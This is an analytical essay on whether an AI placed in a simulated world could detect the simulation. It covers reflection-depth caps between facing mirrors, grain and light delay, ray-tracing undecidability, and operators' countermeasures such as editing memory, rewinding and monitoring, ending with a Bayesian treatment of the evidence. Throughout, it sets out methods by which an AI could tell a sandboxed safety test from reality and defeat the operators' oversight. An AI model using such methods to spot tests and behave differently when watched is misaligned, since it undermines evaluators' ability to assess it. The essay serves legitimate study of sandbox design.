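| Best small mirrors, infrared | 99.99976% | 2.3 million | 4.0 million | *Thermal noise-limited laser stabilization to an 8 mL volume Fabry-Pérot reference cavity* |

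The 25 reflections for the worst museum mirror come close to the 24 in the Granada photograph. The match is partly luck, because the photograph has its own dynamic range and its mirrors were not quite parallel.

The figure of 255 also assumes steps of equal size. Most picture files use the sRGB standard, which spaces the steps more finely in the dark, where human eyes are sensitive. The smallest step there is about 1/3,300 of white, and the count for *R* = 0.90 rises from 52 to 76. In such a file, the images just beyond a cap of 64 should be three or four steps above black. A person would not notice if they were missing, but an AI that reads the pixel values could. To be safe, an operator has to know how the AI's camera stores its pictures as well as how many bits it uses.

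### What a longer row costs the operator

With *R* = 0.90 and an eight-bit camera with equal steps, the operator needs a cap of 52 reflections. This takes little compute because only a small patch of the picture needs the full 53 rays per pixel. With POV-Ray's threshold of 1/255, tracing stops at the right depth automatically.

A better camera hardly changes this, because the formula depends on the logarithm of *D*. The 14-bit camera is 64 times as sensitive as the eight-bit one, but the operator only has to trace 40 more rays in the worst pixels to match it. Longer exposure works the same way. Exposing for ten times as long overexposes the near images but reveals 22 more of the deep ones. A hundred times the original exposure adds another 22. At some point, glare from the overexposed images will hide the deep ones. An AI whose virtual camera has no shutter can try a brighter lamp instead.

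Better mirrors lengthen the visible row much more. For a good mirror, −ln *R* is nearly equal to 1 − *R*, the fraction of light it loses, so cutting the loss to a tenth makes the row about ten times as long. Raising the reflectivity from 90 to 99 percent increases the number of visible reflections from 52 to 551. With the best small mirrors in the table, rendering a single pixel could take more than two million rays. An AI that wants the test to require more computation should therefore focus on improving the mirrors.

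In a world drawn by a graphics program, a mirror's reflectivity is a number in a file, and polishing the mirror changes that number only if someone wrote a rule for polishing. If the simulation's operator sets every mirror to 80 percent, an eight-bit camera with equal brightness steps can record at most 24 reflections. I expect any operator who has thought about mirrors at all to be able to keep this test from exposing the simulation.

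### Grain in place of a sharp end

Russian roulette ends rays at random rather than at a fixed depth, so it leaves no break to find. Real light behaves in much the same way, since a photon that meets a mirror survives with probability *R*. In a single run, Gleyzes and colleagues saw the number of photons between their mirrors drop from one to zero at an unpredictable moment. Only the average of 904 runs showed a smooth exponential decay.

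If a renderer sends 100 rays through each pixel, its images formed by many reflections are about as grainy as those from a camera that catches 100 photons per pixel from the white card. Real cameras catch many more in good light. If a camera catches 20,000 and *R* is 0.9, a typical pixel in the image after 20 reflections is off by 2 percent, compared with about 25 percent for the renderer.

The AI can compare the deep image of the white card with a dark grey card that is exactly as bright when seen directly, so it doesn't need to know in advance how grainy its camera should be. With a real camera, the two patches should be equally grainy, because the number of mirrors a photon has reflected off makes no difference once it reaches the camera. In a world drawn with Russian roulette, the deep image may be much grainier than the grey card.

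How many readings does this take? Grain is the variance of the pixel values, the average squared distance from their mean. An estimate of the variance from *m* readings has a relative error of about √(2/*m*). To be confident, the AI might want the excess to be three times this error. If the deep image has a variance larger by a fraction *e*, it then needs

*m* = 18/*e*²

readings, which can be pixels on an evenly lit card or the same pixel in successive frames, provided the grain is independent from one to the next. A variance twice as large as it should be takes 18 readings, and an excess of 10 percent takes 1,800. With 100 rays against 20,000 photons the variance is more than 150 times too large, and a handful of pixels will do.

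With random stopping, the operator would need about 20,000 rays per pixel to match that camera's grain without smoothing the picture. Following one ray to the 52nd reflection takes far less computation and produces no grain. For plain flat mirrors, then, a long row of reflections with a high cap would hide the simulation better than random stopping. Renderers that smooth their pictures have the opposite problem, since a deep image with less grain than the grey card would look just as odd.

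### Light that arrives late

Between mirrors 2 metres apart, each pair of reflections adds 4 metres to the light's path, which the light takes 13 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel. An image that has gone through 52 reflections therefore shows the room as it was about a third of a microsecond ago. Ordinary renderers leave out this delay. The ray-tracing procedure in the previous section doesn't track how far a ray has travelled, so every reflection in the picture shows the scene at the same instant, even if the depth cap is raised.

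A video camera is much too slow for this test. Between frames at 30 frames a second, light travels 10,000 kilometres, enough to cross the bathroom five million times. The AI needs a laser that flashes for a few nanoseconds and a fast light detector. If the AI bounces the flash between the mirrors and catches a little of the light on each return, the detector should record pulses 13 nanoseconds apart, each 81 percent as strong as the one before when *R* is 0.9. The detectors that Kozlowski and colleagues used respond in 2.3 nanoseconds, so such equipment exists. In a world where light is instantaneous, all the pulses would arrive together.

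It is easier to switch a steady light off and time how long the glow between the mirrors lasts. The brightness falls to 37 percent in a time

τ = *L* / (*c* × (−ln *R*)),

where *L* is the distance between the mirrors and *c* the speed of light. For the bathroom this is 63 nanoseconds. Physicists call the method ring-down and use it routinely to find out how good their mirrors are. Kozlowski and colleagues cut off the laser's supply of light to their 123-metre pair within 10 microseconds and recorded a smooth exponential decay over the following milliseconds, slow enough for cheap electronics to follow. The 130 milliseconds that Kuhr and colleagues measured would span about four frames of ordinary video, if a video camera could see microwaves.

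Better mirrors help the AI here too, because they lengthen the delay as well as the row of reflections. The program's update rate is a harder problem. If it updates the world 60 times a second, nothing in that world can happen within 13 nanoseconds. A flash lasts for at least one update and the detector gives one reading per update, so the AI cannot carry out the test at all, though it might wonder why no instrument in its world can measure anything shorter than a sixtieth of a second.

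### Dirt and tilt

Most short rows of reflections in base reality have ordinary causes, and dirt is the most common. If a film of dust and toothpaste lowers *R* from 0.90 to 0.85, an eight-bit camera records 34 reflections instead of 52. An AI that only counted reflections and compared the count with a textbook might conclude from a dirty mirror that its world was simulated.

Physicists have the same trouble with mirrors kept in a vacuum. In *Temperature-insensitive tunable and stable Fabry-Perot cavity for atomic physics* (2026), the finesse of a pair of mirrors fell from about 21,000 to 6,920 while the experimenters heated the vacuum chamber to clean it. They suspect that one of the pumps contaminated the mirrors. *Characterization of optical systems for the ALPS II experiment* (2016) lists dust, point defects and microscopic roughness as possible causes of unexpected losses in its mirrors.

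The distance between the mirrors can matter as much as dirt. Zhang and colleagues first set their mirrors at a spacing where the microwaves mixed with a wider wave pattern that spilled past the mirrors' edges. Moving the mirrors 1.7 millimetres further apart and cooling them more raised the finesse about a hundredfold. An AI that builds very good mirrors should expect a disappointing row of reflections at first, whether or not its world is simulated.

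None of these faults ends the series of images abruptly. A uniformly dirty mirror has a lower *R*, but *R* is the same at every reflection, so each image is still darker than the last by a fixed proportion. The AI should therefore measure brightness rather than count images. It should also expect the images to fade into darkness between real mirrors. A photograph from the Canadian Association of Physicists (CAP) shows a candle between two mirrors, with the flames receding into what the caption calls "a dark abyss".

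Tilt is more misleading because it can end a row of reflections abruptly. The reflected bathrooms are like a long corridor with a mirror frame every 2 metres, and the corridor is straight if the mirrors are parallel. If they lean towards each other by one degree, every section turns by one degree, and the corridor bends round a circle with a radius of 115 metres. A line of sight soon hits the side of the curved corridor, which means the ray misses the next mirror. From the middle of the bathroom, the AI sees at most 12 reflections with a tilt of one degree and about 40 with a tenth of a degree. To see all 52, it has to set the mirrors parallel to within about 0.06 degrees, or a millimetre across their width.

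At a tilt of one degree, the row ends at about the same reflection as with a depth cap of 12, and the images there are just as bright. But a tilted row curves to one side and disappears behind the edge of a mirror, as the row in the Granada photograph begins to do, while a depth cap puts a black rectangle inside the last frame. If the AI is still in doubt, it can turn one mirror slightly, which moves the end of the row to a different reflection if the cause is tilt but not if it is a depth cap.

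## Whether a simulator could pass every optical test

A deeper cap is enough to hide the simulation from an AI with two flat mirrors. But the AI could add more mirrors, curve them, or put lenses between them. If some arrangement made the light's path too complicated for any finite program to compute, the AI could build that arrangement and see the simulation fail.

A theorem seems to guarantee that such an arrangement exists. In *Computability and Complexity of Ray Tracing*, Reif, Tygar and Yoshida (1994) considered a program that receives a finite list of mirrors and lenses, the position and direction of one ray, and a target point, and must determine whether the ray ever reaches the target. They proved that no program can answer correctly for every three-dimensional arrangement.

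The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. Reif and colleagues showed how to build a computer out of mirrors in which the ray reaches the target if and only if the computation finishes. A program that could always predict whether the ray reaches the target would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist.

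### A computer made of mirrors

The mirrors don't move, so the computer has to store its memory in the ray. Reif and colleagues start from a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. It also has a finite number of states, with rules for what to do in each.

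Each state has its own box of mirrors, which the ray enters through a square window one unit wide. The binary digits of the ray's distance across the window give the symbols from the head leftwards, and the digits of its height give the symbols to the right of the head. If the head is on a 1 and the next two cells to the left hold 0 and 1, with only zeros beyond, the ray enters at 0.101 in binary, or 5/8 of the way across.

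The computer reads a symbol with two flat mirrors that meet at a right angle in the middle of the window. A ray in the left half has 0 as its first digit and leaves to the left, while a ray in the right half has 1 and leaves to the right. Moving the head one cell to the left means deleting the first digit and shifting the others up. In the example, deleting the digit changes 5/8 to 1/8, and the shift doubles that to 1/4.

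Two curved mirrors do the doubling. The first brings parallel rays to a focus, and the second, with twice the focal length, makes them parallel again at twice the spacing. Another pair halves the ray's height, which makes room for the newly written symbol. Flat mirrors then send the ray to the box for the next state, and the target is in the box for the final state.

Reif and colleagues got the same result with glass prisms in place of curved mirrors. Flat mirrors also give this result if some of them let part of the light through and some have coordinates that can't be written as fractions. But if all the mirrors are flat, have coordinates that can be written as fractions, and are either parallel or at right angles to each other, a program can always find the answer using an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the scene.

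A simulator that models the speed of light can handle even the unpredictable mazes. It only has to trace a ray for as long as time has passed in the simulated world, without computing where the ray will end up. With mirrors 2 metres apart, that means 150 million reflections per simulated second, which is a large but finite amount of computation. The AI can't predict the outcome either. If no light has reached the target by evening, it may still arrive the next day, or never.

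The theorem is a problem for ordinary renderers, which ignore light's travel time and must trace the whole path before they can show the frame. They need a stopping rule however fast the computer is.

### Slow problems and shortcuts

An AI might settle for a maze that a program can solve in principle but not in a reasonable time. *Complexity Bounds for Ray Tracing and Illumination in 2D Using Spy Mirrors* (Adejoh, Jakoby and colleagues, 2024) covers two-dimensional mazes in which the number of reflections grows only in proportion to the size of the maze. If the mirrors are all ordinary, a program can follow a ray of light quickly, because each reflection adds only a limited number of digits to the coordinates. With one-way mirrors, which reflect half the light and let the rest through, the problem becomes NP-complete, meaning that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a method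 that finds one quickly in every case.

Their proof turns a number puzzle into a maze. The puzzle is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly *B*. The maze has one module for each number, where a one-way mirror splits the beam. One half continues at the same height, and the other drops by that number of units. After the last module there is a beam for every possible sum, and light reaches a target *B* units down only if the puzzle has a solution. With 60 numbers, there are more than a billion billion ways to choose which ones to add.

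Each split halves the light, which limits the test even though the light seems to try all of these at once and a simulator would have to work through them. A one-watt green laser emits about 2.7 billion billion photons a second, so after 60 modules a given beam carries at most two or three photons a second. With 80 numbers, the AI would wait about five days for one photon, even with perfect mirrors.

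The width of the maze also limits the numbers in the puzzle. If the maze is a metre wide and the beams are half a micrometre apart, about one wavelength of green light, there are only two million positions, so the numbers can't add up to more than two million. An ordinary program can easily solve such a puzzle by listing the reachable totals and updating the list for each new number. With 60 numbers this takes about 120 million simple steps, which a laptop can do in less than a second. The puzzle is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and such numbers are too large for the maze.

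A renderer does not always have to follow light one reflection at a time. *Reflections in an Octagonal Mirror Maze* (Eppstein, 2022) shows this for two-dimensional scenes in which every mirror is horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees and has its ends at whole-number coordinates. A ray in such a scene may reflect an enormous number of times, but a program can find where it ends up in far fewer steps.

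The method works because a ray in such a scene can have only a few slopes and hits each mirror at evenly spaced points. Eppstein puts all these points into one list. A reflection moves whole blocks of the list to new places, like cutting a deck of cards into piles and stacking them in another order. An existing algorithm can work out the result of a huge number of such moves without making them one by one.

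For two parallel mirrors, the shortcut is even simpler. One division gives the number of reflections, *n*, before the ray passes the edge, and *Rⁿ* gives the brightness. The pixel that took two million rays with the best mirrors now takes a handful of operations. An AI that spends years polishing flat mirrors may therefore add almost nothing to the operator's computing load, unless it also puts something between the mirrors that stops the shortcut from working.

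### Why the maze would fail in base reality too

The theorem about mirror computers assumes rays with no width, light with no wavelength and perfectly smooth surfaces. Reif and colleagues note that their own machines are impractical because real light spreads.

A beam of green light must be about 0.7 millimetres wide to stay narrow over one metre. A window a metre across then has room for about 1,400 distinguishable positions, enough for only ten binary digits, so the "endless" tape would have about ten cells on each side. Lenses that refocus the beam might improve on this, but even with positions only a wavelength apart, the window would hold no more than 21 digits.

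Rough mirrors make it worse, because the doubling mirrors also double errors. Suppose a bump displaces the ray by 10 nanometres, the height of the bumps on the mirrors that Kuhr and colleagues used. After the head has moved 27 cells in one direction, the error exceeds a metre and the ray misses the window. The mirrors also absorb some light at every step, so the ray fades out before a long computation finishes.

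Later proofs have the same difficulty. Adejoh, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *The 2D Ray Tracing Problem using ABCD Lenses and Mirrors*, showed that flat mirrors and thin lenses can carry out any computation even in two dimensions. The ray's height stores one half of the tape and its angle stores the other. But they use the small-angle approximation, which treats the sine of an angle as equal to the angle. At 0.02 radians, the largest angle in their example, this is wrong by one part in 15,000, which is enough to corrupt the seventh symbol on the tape. Smaller angles leave room for a few more symbols. Adejoh and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for exact optics. They also describe a proof by Miranda and Ramos that a ball on a billiard table can carry out any computation, but one wall of the table needs a zigzag with ever finer detail, which is impossible for a wall made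 of atoms.

An AI that builds one of these mazes and sees it fail learns nothing about whether its world is simulated, since the maze would fail in base reality too. It should be more suspicious if the maze works, because a renderer could run the mirror computer for longer than real light could. Simulated rays have no width, and programs commonly store positions with 24 or 53 binary digits. To distinguish as many positions as 53 digits can, each one wavelength wide, a real window would have to be 4.5 million kilometres wide, more than ten times the distance to the Moon. The operator can remove this clue by blurring the beam, which takes much less work than making it more exact.

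### Computing detail only where someone looks

Real light may be too blurry to run the ideal computation, but imitating the blur exactly takes a lot of computation. A program that computed light as waves would need to track points in space, several for each wavelength. With ten points per wavelength in each direction, a small bathroom of 10 cubic metres would contain about 8 × 10²² points, and the program would have to update them all many times in every cycle of the wave. An operator would therefore want to compute light this way only where it matters.

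Ray tracing already saves work this way by following only light that reaches the viewer. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that the operator of a whole simulated Earth could save work similarly by leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, storing distant stars in compressed form, and filling in microscopic detail when somebody was about to look at it.

Skipping whatever nobody is watching saves less computation than it seems to, because unwatched things still have effects that can be seen later. Suppose the AI shuts two mirrors, a lamp and a photographic plate in a box and opens it a week later. The operator can skip simulating the week, but when the box opens, the program has to compute what the plate would have recorded, and any shortcut it uses has to produce the right picture.

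Different measurements of the same mirror also have to agree. By the standard formula for scattering, a mirror with bumps about a nanometre high scatters roughly 0.06 percent of green light. The AI could measure the bumps with a microscope and the lost light with a ring-down test. If the program generated plausible bumps for the microscope and took the loss from a file, the two results probably wouldn't match. An operator who knows the formula can choose bumps that fit the loss, but ten instruments make 45 pairs, and each pair may have its own relation to satisfy. At some point it is easier to compute all the readings from one model of the surface.

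Bostrom saw an important exception to detail on demand. People build some devices, most notably computers, so that tiny, unobserved events produce a result they can check. The operator would have to keep simulating such a device in detail even when nobody was looking at it. He thought an advanced civilisation would easily have enough computing power to do this for the computers of his day. An AI can use this exception to check, without mirrors, how much computing power its world contains.

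The operator could use less computation by running the world with coarse physics and raising the accuracy only when the AI builds an instrument, but would have to recognise the instrument in time. A program can easily detect that the AI has picked up an object labelled "microscope", but a drop of water on a piece of glass or the bottom of a wine bottle also magnifies. The program would have to monitor either anything that makes small differences visible or the AI's intentions.

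Computing the extra detail takes time, but the AI wouldn't notice a pause, as a commenter pointed out on *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a LessWrong post several years older than the mirror proposal. The post's author replied that a simulation slower than real time on average would not be much use.

### Microscopes and telescopes

*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* proposed raising a community of AIs in a simulated world where they would believe they were human. One commenter objected that games look realistic only because they stop players from building microscopes, telescopes or particle accelerators. Players know they are in a game, so they accept the wall at the edge of a level and do something else. AIs that believed the world was real would have good reason to keep investigating, and each patch would make the world look stranger. The commenter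 also thought that no human operator could add detail to the stars fast enough once a superintelligence pointed a telescope at them.

The author replied that nobody would have to add stars by hand. The simulation would store an accurate picture of all the light that reaches the Earth, built from the best astronomical data, and a telescope would show part of it. The eye takes in only a small amount of information per second, whether it looks at stars through a telescope or at cells through a microscope. The author argued that, with suitable techniques and consistent physics, neither view takes more computation to simulate than the other, but conceded that instruments would make the simulation harder to program.

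The reply about telescopes works up to a point, because the stars do not react to anything the AI does, so a recording is as good as a simulation. But if the AI builds a better telescope than the ones that supplied the data, the recording is no longer enough, and the operator has to invent detail that stays the same whenever the AI looks again.

The claim about microscopes is partly right. A 256-by-256-pixel picture has 65,536 pixels, whatever it shows. A program can also divide the visible region into a million cells whether that region is 10 centimetres or a tenth of a millimetre wide, so the smaller scale needs no more memory.

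Simulating a region in finer detail takes more time steps. If the grid cells are a thousand times narrower, sound crosses each one in a thousandth of the time, so a straightforward simulation has to update them a thousand times as often. For heat and dissolved substances, it may need a million times as many updates per simulated second, because the time they take to spread across a cell is proportional to the square of its width. The simulator also has to determine what the region contained before the AI looked. Bacteria in a drop of pond water, for example, would have been feeding and dividing all day. A recording of them wouldn't be enough, because the AI can add a poison and watch what happens.

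A deeper flaw in the argument about the eye is that it omits the work needed to compute what the observer sees. In the mirror computer of Reif and colleagues, the observer sees only whether a spot of light appears, but the computation that determines this can be of any length. In a physical example, a particle accelerator may produce billions of collisions for one small bump on a graph, and the simulator has to put the bump in the right place.

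The author's other defence was that very few people do quantum experiments on any given day, so the simulator would rarely have to compute quantum effects. This is reasonable for a simulated human population but weak for an AI looking for mistakes. The commenter assumed, without argument, that a superintelligence would find any flaw, but no AI, however intelligent, can detect a flaw that changes nothing it can measure.

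The author's concession about programming matters more to anyone building a simulated world today than the dispute about how much computation a simulation needs. Ordinary graphics programs contain no cells or atoms for a microscope to show. The AI would see a magnified patch of the image the program puts on the surface, and could notice that this was odd without using a theorem.

### Changing what the observer remembers

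An operator whose simulation fails an optical test can still act on the AI. Bostrom suggested that if a person notices an error in a simulated world, the operator could edit the person's brain to remove the discovery, or go back a few seconds and rerun the episode so that the error doesn't occur. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* also let its operators rewind time, and listen to the AIs' inner monologue.

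The operator of a simulation could defeat any arrangement of mirrors by altering the memory or record of what the test showed, because the operator controls both. This is easier with an AI than with a human brain, since the operator can save the AI's memory as a file and restore it later.

Editing preserves the work the AI has done since the error, but the operator has to find every trace of the discovery. The AI may have written it down, photographed the mirror or told another AI. Rewinding removes all of these traces, but also loses everything else that happened after the last saved copy. Before restarting, the operator also has to either do the full computation needed for a correct reflection or remove the mirror, because an AI in the same state that sees the same bathroom may well repeat the experiment.

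Either way, the operator has to know when the AI has noticed. A monitoring program that catches 99 percent of discoveries has only about a 37 percent chance of catching all of the first hundred. To catch more, it has to understand more of what the AI is thinking. The post objected to using an AI as the monitor because the method loses its point if the monitor has to be nearly as capable as the AIs it watches.

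Rewinding also distorts the safety test the operator built the world to run. If the operator rewinds whenever the AI mentions an odd reflection, the only runs that continue are those where the AI noticed nothing or kept quiet. The longer this goes on, the less the operator can learn from a clean record about whether the AI has been fooled.

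## What the AI must know before a missing reflection counts as evidence

The main objection to the mirror test, made in a one-line reply in Grace's reading group, is that an observation is a discrepancy only relative to a theory of what should have happened. A row of reflections that stops at the twelfth looks wrong only to someone who expects a thirteenth, and the AI has to get the theory behind that expectation from somewhere.

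Suppose an AI grows up in a simulated house with a depth cap of 12. Every pair of facing mirrors it has seen shows 12 reflections and then black. If it wrote a physics textbook, it would include the law that light reflects at most 12 times, and this would be one of its best-supported laws. Human physicists have accepted stranger limits as laws of nature. They learned from experiments that nothing travels faster than light and that an atom absorbs light only in certain fixed amounts.

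### Growing up with twelve reflections

The sandbox proposal *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* argues that such an AI would be easy to fool. A visual system that develops entirely inside a simulated world becomes tuned to that world's statistical patterns, so the operator does not need to imitate base reality closely. The proposal also predicts that the inhabitants of a consistent world would have too little information to speculate usefully about the world outside, and compares such speculation to arguing about God.

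Tuning explains why a short row of reflections would not startle the AI, but it does not stop the AI from measuring the row. Humans discovered X-rays even though their eyes are tuned to sunlight on Earth. An AI that measured the row in its bathroom would find that each image, up to the twelfth, is 90 percent as bright as the one before, and that the next mirror is completely black.

That law is odd even to someone who has never known another. The same mirror returns 90 percent of the light on one bounce and none on a later one, although the mirror hasn't changed. The light would have to carry a record of how many mirrors it has hit. The AI might also ask where the light goes. If lost light warms every other surface in the house but the black mirror stays cool, two of the AI's laws conflict.

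The AI could explain the missing reflections by supposing that light carries a hidden counter that runs out. It could also guess that light elsewhere reflects without limit and that a program imitating it stops early. This guess takes no knowledge of physics outside the simulation, only imagination, and a very intelligent AI might have plenty of that. The blogger titotal quotes Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. An AI that could do this could certainly write down a law of mirrors with no limit of 12 reflections.

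But Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity as a hypothesis, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. To use the mirror test, the AI needs a reason to think that the law without the 12 holds in base reality. If a game engine draws the falling apple, the apple follows the engine's rule for falling objects, and watching more of the video teaches the AI more about the engine.

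The operator can also make the guess less likely. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes developing AIs with something like human empathy and love by testing successive versions safely in simulated worlds. The operator of such tests could set them in a time before computers, among people with no words for programs or simulations. The AI would then not know that pictures of mirrors can come from a calculation that stops early.

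The AI might still suspect that somebody had made its world. Humans suspected this long before they had any physics, perhaps because they made things themselves and could imagine being made. But suspecting a designer is very different from finding a flaw in the design. A civilisation of AIs that did physics for centuries might collect enough oddities to favour a designer. The person who proposed the mirror test promised a single AI an answer after very little experimenting, and to get one that quickly, the AI needs to know in advance what it is looking for.

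### Which assumption failed

An AI that has a textbook of real physics still has to decide what a failed prediction means. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that experiments never test a hypothesis alone, because every prediction follows from several assumptions together. When the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the experiment does not show which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all our beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

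Nineteenth-century astronomers ran into this problem twice. Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had told them to look. Mercury strayed too, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, but nobody found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity.

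The AI's prediction of a thirteenth reflection assumes that its mirrors are clean and parallel, that its camera can record the image, that its textbook describes base reality correctly, and that it is in base reality. It can clean the mirrors, turn one of them slightly and test the camera on a dim card. It cannot check the textbook this way, because all its experiments take place in the world it is asking about. If the reflection is still missing after these checks and the world is real, the textbook is wrong, but if the world is simulated, the textbook may still be right about light outside the simulation.

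So the AI has two explanations for the black rectangle. Either the textbook is right and the world is simulated, or the textbook is wrong and the world may be real. Learning who wrote the textbook, and where, would help it choose between them, but more work with mirrors would not.

### An AI trained on human text

A language model knows about physics outside the simulation, at least if its operator is human, because it learned from text that people wrote in the operator's world. It can use that knowledge in any world the operator builds. For example, if the model controls a robot in a rendered bathroom and sees a row of reflections stop abruptly, it can compare them with how real mirrors behave.

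A model trained on human text also knows how renderers fail, because that text includes the manuals of graphics programs. A model that has read them may recognise both a cap on reflection depth and the particular number. A row that ends after exactly five reflections matches POV-Ray's default setting, and the physics of real mirrors gives no reason for it to stop at five. The AI raised in the simulated house lacks this kind of knowledge as well as the first.

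Knowledge of real-world physics helps only if the AI has learned it correctly. The person who proposed the mirror test says that facing mirrors show many images if the world is real, but doesn't mention that the images fade along the row. An AI that relied on popular descriptions of endless reflections might count about 24 in the museum mirrors in Granada and wrongly conclude that it was in a simulation.

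The operator could not remove this knowledge just by deleting every passage about facing mirrors, because other parts of physics depend on the same behaviour. Many lasers pass light back and forth between mirrors, some more than a hundred times, and physicists have stored microwaves for over a billion reflections. To give the AI a consistent physics with a limit of 12 reflections, the operator would have to rewrite every description of these devices and of everything people discovered with them. If one old article about lasers survived, the AI could notice the conflict.

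It is much easier to make the AI doubt its text than to invent a consistent alternative. The operator can change a few hundred facts at random and tell the AI that it has done so. The AI then has no way of knowing whether the facts about mirrors are among them. This is why the proposer's condition of "unfalsified knowledge" is so demanding, since the AI's physics has to be true and the AI also has to be confident that it is.

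### The test in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the effect of this doubt. The AI multiplies its prior odds that the world is simulated by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the world is simulated divided by its probability if it is not. The probabilities in this example are invented.

Say the AI begins with a probability of 0.5 that its world is simulated. It thinks that a simulated world would show a visible depth cap with probability 0.3, because many operators would hide the cap or trace the light far enough. In base reality, it gives only a probability of 0.001 to seeing something that looks like a cap, for example because of a fault in its camera that it failed to notice. If it sees a cap, the probability that the world is simulated becomes

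0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.997.

If it sees no cap, the probability becomes

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.41.

Now suppose the AI gives a probability of 20 percent to not knowing the true physics. If it doesn't, a cut-off after 12 reflections might be a law of nature, and the AI considers one as likely in base reality as in a simulated world, at 0.3. The overall probability of seeing a cap in base reality is then

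0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0608,

and seeing one raises the probability of a simulation only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.0608), or 0.83. Nearly all of the remaining 17 percent goes to the possibility that the world is real and the textbook wrong. The possibility that the world is real and the textbook right gets about 0.2 percent. That is the Duhem-Quine problem in numbers: the AI can be almost sure that one of its assumptions was false and still not know which.

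| Doubt about the physics | Likelihood ratio of a visible cap | Probability of a simulation after seeing a cap | After seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 0.997 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 75 | 0.987 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even a 1 percent doubt cuts the likelihood ratio to a quarter of its value. If *q* is the probability that the AI does not know the true physics, the ratio is

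0.3 / (0.001 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q*),

which is always less than 1/*q*. With a doubt of 20 percent, no mirror test can multiply the odds by more than five. Better mirrors and repeated measurements only reduce the 0.001, which is already too small to matter. An AI with no source of outside physics is in the bottom row of the table, where the test has no effect at all. The one-line reply describes that row.

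The result also depends on how likely a cut-off would be under unknown physics, and 0.3 may be too high. Unknown physics could differ from the textbook in many ways, very few of which involve mirrors that turn black at the thirteenth visit. If the AI lowers the figure to 0.03 and keeps its 20 percent doubt, seeing a cut-off gives a probability of about 0.98 that the world is simulated. So an AI that is unsure of its physics can still learn something from the test if it has good reason to think a sharp cut-off is much less likely as a law of physics than as a setting in a program.

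### Why a long row proves little

When the AI trusts its physics, seeing a cap on the number of reflections multiplies the odds of a simulation by 300, because a visible cap is rare in base reality. A long row with no visible cap is common in both kinds of world, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 0.7.

Repeating the test provides less evidence than it would if the passes were independent, because the same program draws every mirror in the house. Thirteen independent passes, each multiplying the odds of a simulation by 0.7, would lower its probability from 0.5 to just under 1 percent. But suppose that 60 percent of simulated worlds have operators who hide the cap perfectly, and the other 40 percent show it three times out of four. The overall chance that one test in a simulated world reveals the cap is again 0.3. However many mirrors the AI checks, it can't rule out the operators who hide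 the cap perfectly, so the probability of a simulation never drops below 0.375.

The starting probability matters just as much. Another commenter in Grace's thread imagined 63 billion simulated humans and 7 billion apparently real ones, and concluded that each should assign a 90 percent probability to being simulated. If the AI starts at 90 percent, a pass with the original numbers lowers its probability to 86 percent.

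A pass is even weaker evidence for an AI that has just left a world with a visible cap on reflections, because it should expect any simulated world further out to have a better renderer. Suppose the AI again starts with a 0.9 probability that it is in a simulation, and expects only 5 percent of simulated outer worlds to have a visible cap. Seeing a long row of reflections then lowers that probability to 0.895.

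### Tests that need no outside physics

Three of the signs Yudkowsky and Soares list in *If Anyone Builds It* depend on comparing the world with the AI itself, or with the kind of world that could exist on its own. Their argument does not rely on the AI knowing the laws of base reality.

One sign that a world is real is that it contains a plausible account of where the AI came from. Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks, falls far short of this. Its laws could not produce a real AI at scale, and an AI that found English writing there could reasonably ask who had invented English. On Earth, the AI would find chip factories, data centres and the engineers who built it, along with fossil evidence of how humans evolved.

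But an operator can provide a false account that is just as satisfying. The inhabitants in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* would believe they were human, so they would explain their existence by birth and evolution and notice no gap in the explanation. The post also suggested changing the simulated world's science so that brains seemed far more powerful than they are and computers weaker. The inhabitants would then expect real AI to be far off and have less reason to suspect that they were AIs themselves. The author admitted that changing the science too much would make the inhabitants less useful for developing new technology.

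Physics does not fully explain our own world either. The standard model of particle physics contains at least 19 numbers, including the mass of the electron, that physicists have to measure because no theory gives their values. An AI that treated every unexplained number as a sign of a programmer would conclude that Earth was simulated, whether or not it was.

Evidence that the world has far more computing power than the AI needs to run is harder to fake. The AI can give the world's computers problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. It can also stir a tank of water, calculate how the water should swirl in a few places, and compare that with what it observes. Each success shows that whatever runs the world can do at least as much computing as the test required.

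Checking how much computing a world contains is a good test for a simulation run by humans. Simulating a computer that really does its work takes at least as much computing as that computer provides, unless the operator knows a shortcut. So a world that runs in one data centre cannot contain hundreds of data centres of the same size, all working at full power. An AI that confirmed they were working would know, without using a mirror, that it was outside any world its makers could have built. This is a more serious problem than any optical artefact for a safety scheme that relies on human-made layers of simulation.

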